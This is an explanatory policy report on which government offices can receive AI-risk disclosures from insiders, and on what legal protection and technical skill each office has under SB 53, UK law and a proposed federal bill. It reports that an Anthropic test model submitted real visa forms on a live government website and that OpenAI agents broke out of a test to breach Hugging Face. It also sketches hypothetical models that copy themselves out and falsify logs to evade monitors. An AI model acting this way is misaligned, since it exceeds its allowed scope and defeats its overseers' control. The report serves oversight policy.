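# Attorneys general and AI safety institutes as recipients of AI risk disclosures

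## The offices that can receive reports about AI risk

Employees of AI companies sometimes conclude that a model their employer is building is dangerous, or that the employer is breaking the law in how it handles the danger, and some of them tell the government. Such a report is a disclosure, and the person who makes it is an insider. An insider can report to an attorney general or to a technical body. An attorney general is a government's chief law officer, whose office can investigate and sue a company but usually has few people who could tell whether the results of a model test are alarming. A technical body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States or the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, employs people who test models but has little or no power to make a company do anything.

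Five qualities of an office matter to an insider deciding where to report. Legal protection means the law stops an employer from punishing the insider for reporting to that office. Skill means someone there can judge the technical claim. Power is what the office can do if it believes the claim, such as demanding documents or going to court. Secrecy means the office can keep the report safe, since a useful report may contain trade secrets, classified material or details that would help someone build a weapon. Independence is the office's distance from AI companies and from politicians with a stake in the outcome.

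### What each office is and does

Every US state has an attorney general, and voters elect the office-holder directly in 43 states, including California. California's office dates from the state's first constitution, in 1849. Its lawyers normally sue companies over fraud or pollution, defend state agencies and argue criminal appeals. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act makes the California Attorney General a recipient of insiders' reports about the most powerful AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Attorneys general in other states may therefore receive such reports too.

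The US Attorney General heads the Department of Justice and answers to the President, who nominates and can dismiss them. Congress created the office in 1789. The department prosecutes federal crimes, represents the government in court and oversees the FBI. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump backed "tremendous self-regulation" for the AI industry at a meeting with technology executives in September 2026, and named the Justice Department and the FBI as institutions that could address wrongdoing. Under that plan, the department is the federal backstop for wrongdoing, but not for dangers that involve no wrongdoing.

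The Biden administration set up CAISI in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST now officially calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. Much of the center's published work still uses the older abbreviation, CAISI.

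The center answers to the Secretary of Commerce through NIST, and its mission is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial systems. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The staff recently assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft that they released for public comment in November. (Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.) In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas, including spreading AI through the US economy, tracking competition with China and supporting secure deployment. Neither that list nor the mission statement mentions complaints from employees of the companies whose models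 the center tests.

UK AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to the department's Secretary of State. Its researchers test frontier models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation, and study how safeguards fail. It has run some of these tests jointly with CAISI, according to NIST.

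The European Commission established the EU AI Office within its own structure in early 2024. The office has technical staff and regulates providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Much of its routine work is drafting guidance and checking that providers meet their duties. Anyone professionally connected to a provider can report violations to the office through an anonymous online inbox, in any EU language.

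The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which has existed in its present form since 2013, answers to the governor and mostly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. It is neither a law office nor a technical body for AI, but SB 53 made it the office that receives AI companies' reports of serious incidents. Its cybersecurity center hosts the reporting portal, which is open to both developers and members of the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

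### Reports from insiders and reports from companies

The reports that companies send to Cal OES differ from insiders' disclosures, though both are called reports. An insider often makes a disclosure without the employer's knowledge, and the law mainly serves to protect that person. A company incident report is one that the law requires the company to make after an event defined in advance. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes this kind of report as a formal notification to a designated government body. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident (a term defined below) to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

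An episode from 2026 shows the difference between a company's report on its own model and a disclosure. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Over May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself told the government. If Anthropic had kept quiet and an engineer on the project had gone to the California Attorney General, the same facts would have arrived as a disclosure.

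*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned before SB 53, treats whistleblower protection and incident reporting as separate tools. It values whistleblower protection for bringing out information beyond what developers choose to publish, and incident reporting for tracking the harm that models do once people are using them. In practice, each makes up for a weakness in the other. A company files an incident report only if it notices the event, decides that it meets the definition, and sends the form. If it fails to send a required form, it has broken the law, and an employee can then disclose that.

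An employee could use the Cal OES portal as a member of the public, but this looks like a poor route for an insider. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and SB 53 does not include Cal OES in its list of recipients for protected disclosures.

At the federal level, company reporting is still taking shape. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published the same month by NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, includes notifying the government among its ten voluntary practices. These measures cover what companies tell the government and offer nothing to an employee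 who disagrees with the company's account.

### Breaking the law and being dangerous

If a developer falsely announces that it has tested a new model for knowledge of biological weapons, an employee who reports this is reporting a breach of law, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But employees can also see a danger where there may be no breach. For example, the developer might run the test, publish the result honestly and follow its own written safety procedures fully, while the people who ran the test still think the model could escape the company's control.

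SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with that framework, report incidents and tell the truth. The act penalizes failures in those duties, but it does not penalize building a dangerous model. A report of danger alone may therefore give the Attorney General no grounds to sue, unless another law covers the conduct.

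*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, states that the California Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. It also notes that SB 53 does not require companies to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger. The closest requirement is that large developers send Cal OES a summary, normally quarterly, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law otherwise relies on employees to report dangers.

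Employees' legal protection also depends on whether they report a violation of law or only a danger. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. It does not cover reports of danger where no law is broken. SB 53 extended protection to such reports about AI, but only for some employees. A software engineer with no safety duties is therefore protected when reporting that the company lied about a test, but may not be when reporting only that the test result was alarming.

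For a technical body the distinction hardly matters. CAISI's evaluators want to know what a model can do, and whether its maker has broken a California statute is someone else's business. Real reports will often mix the two, though. If a company describes a risk to the public in much milder terms than its own staff use internally, then an account of the danger may also be evidence of a false statement, and that is something an attorney general can use. (SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so the gap between the two versions would have to be a real one.)

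### How SB 53 defines the people and the risks

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Only covered employees of frontier developers may safely report a danger that breaks no law. These are the employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

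It is unclear exactly how many people qualify for whistleblower protection under California's AI law. LawAI thinks most staff whose work touches on safety probably do. A broad reading of the law includes anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one includes only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide between them. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of flaws. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

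What a covered employee may report, apart from violations of the act, is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also be doing one of these things:

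- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent, using steps that are not already public, would fall within the definition if its developer were about to release it without working safeguards. A model that helped a criminal gang shut down a hospital network would fall outside it, however many patients died, if humans directed each step of the attack. The threshold also excludes a risk of exactly 50 deaths, and a risk of hundreds of deaths that would occur one at a time in unconnected events. LawAI notes that New York's existing whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm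 to even one person. It worries that employees who cannot calculate whether a novel risk meets the threshold will not report it.

A critical safety incident is something that has already happened. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
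- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This is the version in the Business and Professions Code, which determines what companies must report. The Labor Code version, which determines who is a covered employee, differs in the first item, where damage to or loss of property is enough. A theft of model weights that caused a large financial loss but hurt no one would therefore count in deciding which employees the law protects, but the company would not have to report it as an incident.

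The fourth kind, which requires that a model deceive its own developer, is the only one that requires no harm. A model that falsified its activity logs during routine work, to hide from its monitors that it was copying itself to outside servers, would very likely qualify. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The first three kinds all require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which a break-in at a software company need not involve. The breach looks like a clear "control incident" under the federal agencies' voluntary standard, which uses that term for significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, whether or not anyone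 outside is affected. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contains proposals that would expand incident reporting in the state, but they are not yet law.

The reporting threshold applies to the company, not its employees. Even though OpenAI had nothing to file about the Hugging Face breach, a covered employee who saw it could have taken the matter to the California Attorney General if the breach gave reasonable cause to believe that the company's models posed a specific and substantial danger of escaping control and doing damage on the scale that SB 53 requires.

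## Which offices the law protects an insider for telling

An insider who reports to the wrong office can lose her job and have no legal remedy, even if she is right about the danger. California law protects employees who report lawbreaking to almost any government agency. But when the danger they report breaks no law, it protects them only if they tell one of the few recipients listed in SB 53.

### The recipients in SB 53

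SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. The section bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee who discloses a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules, to one of these recipients:

- the Attorney General;
- "a federal authority";
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

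Developers may not use a confidentiality agreement, any other contract or a company policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a qualifying danger to the Attorney General. If the company punishes her for reporting, she can sue. She must first show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can restrain the company during the case and order it to pay her legal fees if she wins. The threat of such a suit probably matters more to a company than the state's penalty for retaliation. LawAI puts that penalty at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks the act's transparency rules.

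Inside the company, SB 53 protects an employee for telling her own managers. It protects her for telling another colleague only if he is also a covered employee and has authority to look into the problem, so a company lawyer who doesn't help manage safety incidents may not count. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any the disclosure accuses. LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for the belief. An employee with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel as intended and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified her and retaliated.

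Journalists and the general public are not on the list. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

### Which Attorney General, and which federal authorities

Section 1107.1 refers to "the Attorney General" without specifying whose. LawAI reads this as California's, and the rest of the act supports that reading. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to send the state Legislature and the Governor an anonymized yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, starting in January 2027, and a California statute would be unlikely to give that job to the head of the US Department of Justice. The section also had no need to list the US Attorney General separately, because it already covers reports to federal authorities. The ambiguity should therefore not affect insiders, since a report to either office is protected. But the section does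 not list other states' attorneys general, so it would not protect a covered employee in San Francisco who tells New York's attorney general about a danger that breaks no law.

Covered employees may also call the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7 of the California Labor Code set up the hotline for reports of possible violations of statutes, rules and corporate duties, and SB 53 later opened it to reports of catastrophic danger. The office must refer each call to the appropriate government authority. During the initial review, the reviewer must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential. LawAI criticizes California's external channels for requiring neither anonymity nor confidentiality. That seems fair for people who write to the Attorney General directly, but hotline callers get this temporary confidentiality. SB 53 also exempts covered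 employees' reports from the state's public records law, so an employer cannot force the state to release one through a records request.

The meaning of "federal authority" is less clear, because the act doesn't define it. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so it would qualify in ordinary speech. An employer's lawyer could reply that "authority" elsewhere in the same sentence means power over a person or a problem, and that CAISI has no power over any developer. But courts must construe SB 53 liberally. Its rule on imminent dangers also refers to agencies "with jurisdiction", while its list of protected recipients contains no such condition, which suggests that the drafters left it out deliberately. The narrow reading would also give the phrase little effect, since no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. A court would probably count CAISI, but until one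 rules on the point, an insider who tells only CAISI takes some risk.

LawAI is less sure about Congress and suggests the phrase may not include its members. A committee holding an inquiry is a safer choice than an individual senator, at least for reports of lawbreaking, because California's older whistleblower law separately protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing.

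### Reports of lawbreaking

That older law is the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), which protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" and does not list approved agencies. SB 53 leaves it intact and confirms that employees outside the new act's definition of "covered employee" can use it to report breaches of the act. For example, section 1102.5 should protect a payroll clerk who learns that a developer hid a critical safety incident and tells the California Attorney General, Cal OES or CAISI.

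If the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident has passed and an insider has good grounds to think that the company filed nothing, she is still protected even if someone in the legal department did file. LawAI points out that this has the useful side effect of giving companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

An insider can therefore safely report a broken rule to Cal OES, but not a danger alone. If a safety researcher tells the office she thinks her company's quarterly risk summary to it is materially misleading, she is reporting a breach and section 1102.5 protects her. Oddly, she has no protection if she tells the office she thinks the summary is honest but the company has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

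The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed any protection for employees who report dangers that break no law. They argued that existing law was already strong, and that tying protection to illegality draws a clear line, whereas researchers may disagree about what counts as a risk. The uncertainty over who is a covered employee supports their point about clarity. But their position would have left employees unprotected in the cases where the law is furthest behind the technology.

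### How company incident reports moved to Cal OES

Cal OES may be missing from the list of protected recipients because the list was written before the bill gave the office a role. Legislative staff analyses of SB 53 as it changed during 2025 show when the two kinds of report began going to different offices.

In April the bill had no incident reporting provisions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it protected employees who reported a danger to the Attorney General, to "federal authorities" or to a colleague with authority to investigate. By July the bill also required companies to report incidents to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on July 16, describes a reporting mechanism run by the Attorney General, who would have to review every incident report from a developer. At that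 stage the whistleblower protections covered all of a large developer's employees and barred the developer from silencing outside firms that helped it assess catastrophic risk.

In August the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that California's Department of Justice, which the state Attorney General heads, expected to spend about $1.1 million on the plan in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. This would pay for outside consultants and eight staff: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The department told the committee that it could not absorb the cost and would need new funding.

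The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 version, describes companies reporting to the Attorney General, but the floor analysis of the September 5 version has them reporting to Cal OES. The same amendments dropped a plan for the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the Legislature. The Attorney General kept the power to sue and remained the state recipient for insiders' disclosures.

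None of these analyses explains the move to Cal OES. The Assembly privacy committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from September 11, lists thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but the change in where incident reports go is not among them. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of that day's hearing, no legislator asks about the change. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the committee only that the amendments followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration". A witness from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also described negotiations with the Governor's administration.

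Cost may have been a reason for sending incident reports to Cal OES instead of the Department of Justice, which had demanded money, but the later floor analyses give no sign that anyone counted a saving. They repeat the August estimate unchanged, including the department's cost of reviewing reports it would no longer receive. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) mentions that the cybersecurity center at Cal OES already coordinates information sharing. That would make the center a sensible place to send the reports, but the analysis presents it as background, not as the reason. It may also have mattered, though this is a guess, that Cal OES answers to the Governor, whose staff took part in the negotiations, while the Attorney General does not.

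The amendments gave Cal OES a large role in the act but did not add it to the recipients in section 1107.1. The omission may have been an oversight, or it may have been deliberate, since the drafters changed the whistleblower provisions in other ways that summer, including dropping contractors. It matters a little less because SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass a covered employee's report to appropriate state agencies, presumably including Cal OES.

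### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would create a national rule, but it won't protect anyone unless it becomes law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could report to a supervisor or to a colleague they reasonably believe can investigate or deal with the problem.

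Employees could report breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art systems, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category requires no lawbreaking and has no threshold of deaths or damage, so it is much wider than SB 53's catastrophic risk. It does require that someone failed to respond properly to the danger, but an employee who reasonably but wrongly believed there was such a failure would still have protection.

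An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if 180 days passed without a final decision. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay. An employer could not make her sign these rights away or force her into arbitration first.

CAISI does not appear in the bill, and it fits the general categories badly. The bill leaves "regulatory" undefined, but a regulator usually makes or enforces binding rules. CAISI does neither, and NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, so the center's director would be a weak candidate for an "appropriate regulatory official". The best argument for including CAISI is that the relevant agency is the whole Department of Commerce. Commerce does regulate, for instance through export controls on advanced chips, and a report to one of its offices is arguably a report to the department.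 An employer would answer that CAISI itself does not regulate.

When an employee reports to a colleague, the bill protects her if she reasonably believed the colleague had the authority to act. It makes no such allowance for reports to government offices, so an insider who mistook CAISI for a regulator might lose her protection even if the mistake was reasonable. If the bill became law in this form, the cautious course would be to report to the US Attorney General or a member of Congress. The California Attorney General would probably qualify too, since the bill refers to "law enforcement" agencies without limiting them to federal ones.

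### Prescribed persons in the United Kingdom

British law sets different conditions for different recipients, and protection is harder to get the further the recipient is from the worker's employer. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added these rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They cover a disclosure if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of problem, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger need not break any law, and a danger to one person is enough. Many contractors and agency workers have the same rights as employees.

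The easiest route is to tell the employer, and the next easiest is to tell a "prescribed person", an outside body or official that ministers have listed to receive reports on particular subjects. The list includes the Financial Conduct Authority for financial services and the Information Commissioner for data protection. A worker who goes to a prescribed person must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that recipient's subject and that her information is substantially true. She does not have to tell her employer first or justify going outside the company.

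UK AISI is not a prescribed person, and no prescribed person is listed specifically for the safety of frontier AI models. The Health and Safety Executive may be the nearest fit because its entry covers dangers to the public from work activities, but a model escaping its developer's control is very different from the hazards the agency normally handles.

A worker can still get protection for a report to UK AISI, but she has to prove more. Under section 43G of the 1996 act, she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions:

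- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
- she reasonably expects her employer to punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person;
- there is no prescribed person for the matter, and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence if she tells it.

Section 43H drops these three conditions for "exceptionally serious" failures, which should include a credible risk of mass death. The rest of the test still applies, including the requirement that the disclosure be reasonable. In judging this, an employment tribunal must consider whom the insider told, and telling a government institute that tests these models is much easier to defend than telling a newspaper. She would still have to make the disclosure before the tribunal decided. Telling her employer first would strengthen her case considerably, but would also alert it.

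### One danger reported to four offices

Suppose a safety researcher's job at a frontier developer in San Francisco is to test whether models can escape the company's control. She concludes that the newest model could, and that it might then carry out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The company has run every test it promised, published the results honestly and decided that the risk is acceptable. She is a covered employee with reasonable cause for her belief, and nobody has broken a law.

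| Office she tells | Does a whistleblower statute protect her? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Yes | Labor Code section 1107.1(a)(1) |
| Cal OES | No | Section 1107.1 omits it, and section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law |
| CAISI | Probably | Section 1107.1(a)(1), if CAISI is a "federal authority" |
| UK AISI | No | It is not a US federal authority, and section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law |

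Telling Cal OES would still be risky for an insider who had gone to the Attorney General first. The company could fire her over the second report and cite an alleged breach of her confidentiality agreement as its legitimate, independent reason. She would do better to ask the Attorney General to pass the report on, though SB 53 only permits the Attorney General to do so and does not require it.

Small changes in the facts would change these answers considerably. If she had no safety duties, neither California provision would protect her for telling any of the four offices. If instead the company had published a false account of the test, she could safely report that to any of the three American offices, whatever her job.

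An insider in the developer's London office would probably have to rely on British law, since LawAI notes that California's protections cover only employees whose contracts are under California law. None of the four offices is a prescribed person, so a disclosure to any of them would have to qualify under section 43G or 43H. A disclosure to UK AISI would be the easiest to justify.

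## Whether each office has the skill to assess a report

Once an insider's report has safely reached an office, someone there has to work out whether it is true. Suppose the safety researcher in San Francisco, who believes her company's newest model could escape the company's control, brings logs from 200 trial runs in a sealed test environment. In nine of them, the model tried to copy itself to an outside server. She also brings a memo in which her managers conclude that the company's monitoring would catch any real attempt.

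### Five steps in judging a technical report

The office first has to understand what the person reporting is claiming. A model that "tried to copy itself" may have written down a plan, typed a command that failed, or actually moved its own weights across a network, which are very different findings. Someone who has run model evaluations could probably work out which one happened in an afternoon, using the person's documents and a phone call, but a fraud lawyer might not know to ask which one was meant.

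Then someone has to judge the evidence. She may have hinted in her instructions to the model that copying itself would help with the task, or the automatic grader may have counted harmless file transfers as escape attempts. If the company replied that it had repeated the test 20 times and seen nothing, that would be weak evidence against her report, because a model that makes an attempt in 4.5% of runs, as hers did, would get through 20 runs without one about 40% of the time (0.955^20 ≈ 0.40). The company would need about 65 runs without an attempt to bring that chance down to 5%.

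Reproducing the result is much harder. Testers need the same version of the model and the same tools and instructions that let it act on a computer. The researcher can't bring them the model, because companies guard the weights closely and taking them would probably be a crime. Unless the company has published the weights, the office needs the company's cooperation or a legal order, and either may reveal that someone has made a disclosure. An office that routinely tests the company's models could hide her test in a larger batch.

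The office must also estimate how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen. It needs people who know how well real companies defend their networks to assess an escaping model, and virologists to assess a model that gives advice on viruses. Timing depends on the company's plans, such as whether it will release the model next week or already uses it internally.

Finally, the office has to decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate for the danger. Part of this is reading documents to see whether the company followed its own published framework, which lawyers do well. The rest takes experiments. For example, testing whether a monitor catches escape attempts means trying to get some past it.

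| Step | Staff | Computing power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the claim | One person who has run model evaluations | None | The insider's documents |
| Judge the evidence | Evaluation researchers with good statistics | An ordinary computer | Full logs, including runs the insider left out |
| Reproduce the result | Engineers who can build test environments | A few servers if the weights are public, otherwise the company's own systems | The exact model version and its tools |
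| Estimate the harm | Specialists in the field concerned | Little, unless the estimate needs new tests | Release plans and sometimes intelligence |
| Check the safeguards | People who attack safeguards for a living, and lawyers | Enough for thousands of attempts | The monitoring system, internal policies and ideally a version of the model that does not refuse requests |

Many reports can be assessed without all of this expertise. If an engineer says the company announced a biological weapons test that it never ran, the office has to establish whether the test took place. Emails and calendars may settle that, and an attorney general's staff know how to read them.

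### The California Attorney General's office

The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed 6,093 posts and $1.3 billion for California's Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The department already has cybercrime and consumer protection sections and a forensic services bureau, but very few of the proposed posts relate to frontier AI.

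The budget proposed eight posts for SB 53, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million annually after that. These match the eight the department requested in 2025, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) places in the Consumer Protection Section. None of the eight is obviously an AI researcher, and the IT specialists may be there to run a reporting system. The outside consultants in the request could provide some of the missing expertise. Because Cal OES now reviews company incident reports in the department's place, the staff may have more time for reports from insiders, if the Legislature funded all eight posts.

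In 2025 the Legislature considered a much larger investment in the office's skills. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 69 would have required the Attorney General to set up a program of in-house AI expertise. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the Attorney General would have had to:

- designate a team or office for legal and policy issues about AI;
- recruit or train legal and technical staff with specialized knowledge of AI and machine learning;
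- work with universities, civil rights organizations and technical experts;
- report to the Legislature every year from 2027.

McNerney argued that "our state institutions lack the capacity and expertise to fully understand these powerful technologies". The committee's analysis recorded no opposition and mostly discussed other bills the Attorney General might have to enforce, on subjects such as companion chatbots, automated decisions about people and price-fixing by algorithm. Staff who specialized in those subjects would not necessarily know how to interpret an escape test.

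The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) put the cost at $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, for 28 staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not run the program without new money. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on what is now CAISI. California was considering a program nearly as large, but it would have spread the staff across several legal divisions without giving them a laboratory. The department's AI staff would also have needed outside help, since the consultants' job included supplying them with AI expertise.

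Two Assembly committees approved SB 69 with no votes against it, but the Appropriations Committee then held it on suspense, the stage at which it weighs bills with significant costs against each other. The cost probably counted against SB 69, although the committee does not have to give reasons. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 69* (2025) gives the bill's status on August 29 as "Held in committee and under submission." CARB, the state's air regulator, tracked the bill because it began as an air pollution bill, and its *Senate Bill 69 (McNerney, Jerry), Artificial Intelligence Program* (2025) lists it as dead.

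*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In February 2026, Bonta said the office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Neither account gives the number of technologists. Reuters also reported that legislators were still considering a bill to require such a program. Without such a law, a later attorney general could let the program lapse.

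The case Bonta discussed in that interview concerned xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of adults and potentially of minors. The office sent the company a cease-and-desist letter within weeks, but recognizing the problem with such images takes no technical skill. The San Francisco researcher's logs are harder to assess, because the alarming part might be one command among thousands of ordinary ones.

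Bonta's new staff may be able to follow her claim and judge her evidence, depending on whom the office has hired. The office has no known facility for running frontier models and would need outside help to test the monitor. It could ask other state agencies about the harm, and its lawyers are well placed to compare the company's conduct with its published framework.

Lawyers can also ask an AI model to explain an evaluation log or check the statistics, and the best models would do this well. The office would have to be careful whose model it used, since pasting an insider's evidence into her employer's product could expose her.

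### Other states' attorneys general

A few other attorneys general have technical staff. New York's has a Bureau of Internet and Technology, along with data scientists who support its lawyers across many kinds of case. The data scientists are skilled at finding patterns in company records, which would help in investigating fraud or a false statement about a test. Data science is closer to AI evaluation than law is, but someone who spends their time analyzing rent records has probably never tried to get a model to evade a monitor.

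When many states investigate one company together, they split the work and the cost of outside experts, so a small state can rely on a specialist it could not afford alone. In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah launched an AI task force, with OpenAI and Microsoft taking part. A task force can teach lawyers about the technology, but an insider at either company might reasonably hesitate to have her report discussed there.

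Much of the AI work in attorneys general's offices concerns products that harm consumers, especially children. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told Reuters that harm from AI and social media is "the consumer protection fight of our time". Staff who know chatbots well may have few chances to learn about models that only a developer's employees have used.

Borrowing specialists from elsewhere in state government may not help much either. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, which found that states are creating AI leadership roles quickly but that many lack staff, funding and authority. The people in those roles help run a state government's own use of AI, so most would be unlikely choices to examine a frontier model even with full budgets.

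### Cal OES

The Governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53. Those two people would have to cover a subject in which companies employ hundreds of specialists. The same list proposed three posts and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, though that work requires coordination with local governments across the state, whereas only a handful of companies will file frontier AI incident reports.

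The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee says the money is for the incident portal and a confidential channel for companies' risk summaries, neither of which involves testing a model. The administration told the committee that earlier estimates left out Cal OES's costs because the bill was amended late. The Legislature therefore gave Cal OES the job before anyone had published an estimate of the cost.

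At least one recruit to Cal OES has relevant expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 guide to implementing SB 53, has since moved there from the University of Oxford. The guide covers how to triage information about AI incidents, so Chen should have no trouble following a typical report. The guide does not give Chen's role at Cal OES. A unit this small could also lose its expertise if one person left.

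Colleagues at the Cal OES cybersecurity center could help assess some kinds of report. The budget proposed two more posts there to write a playbook on AI and cybersecurity. SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026) reports that the center will also house a new program that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to attacks. The center's analysts should be able to tell whether an AI agent broke into an outside server, but they are less likely to know whether a model behaved well in a test because it recognized the test.

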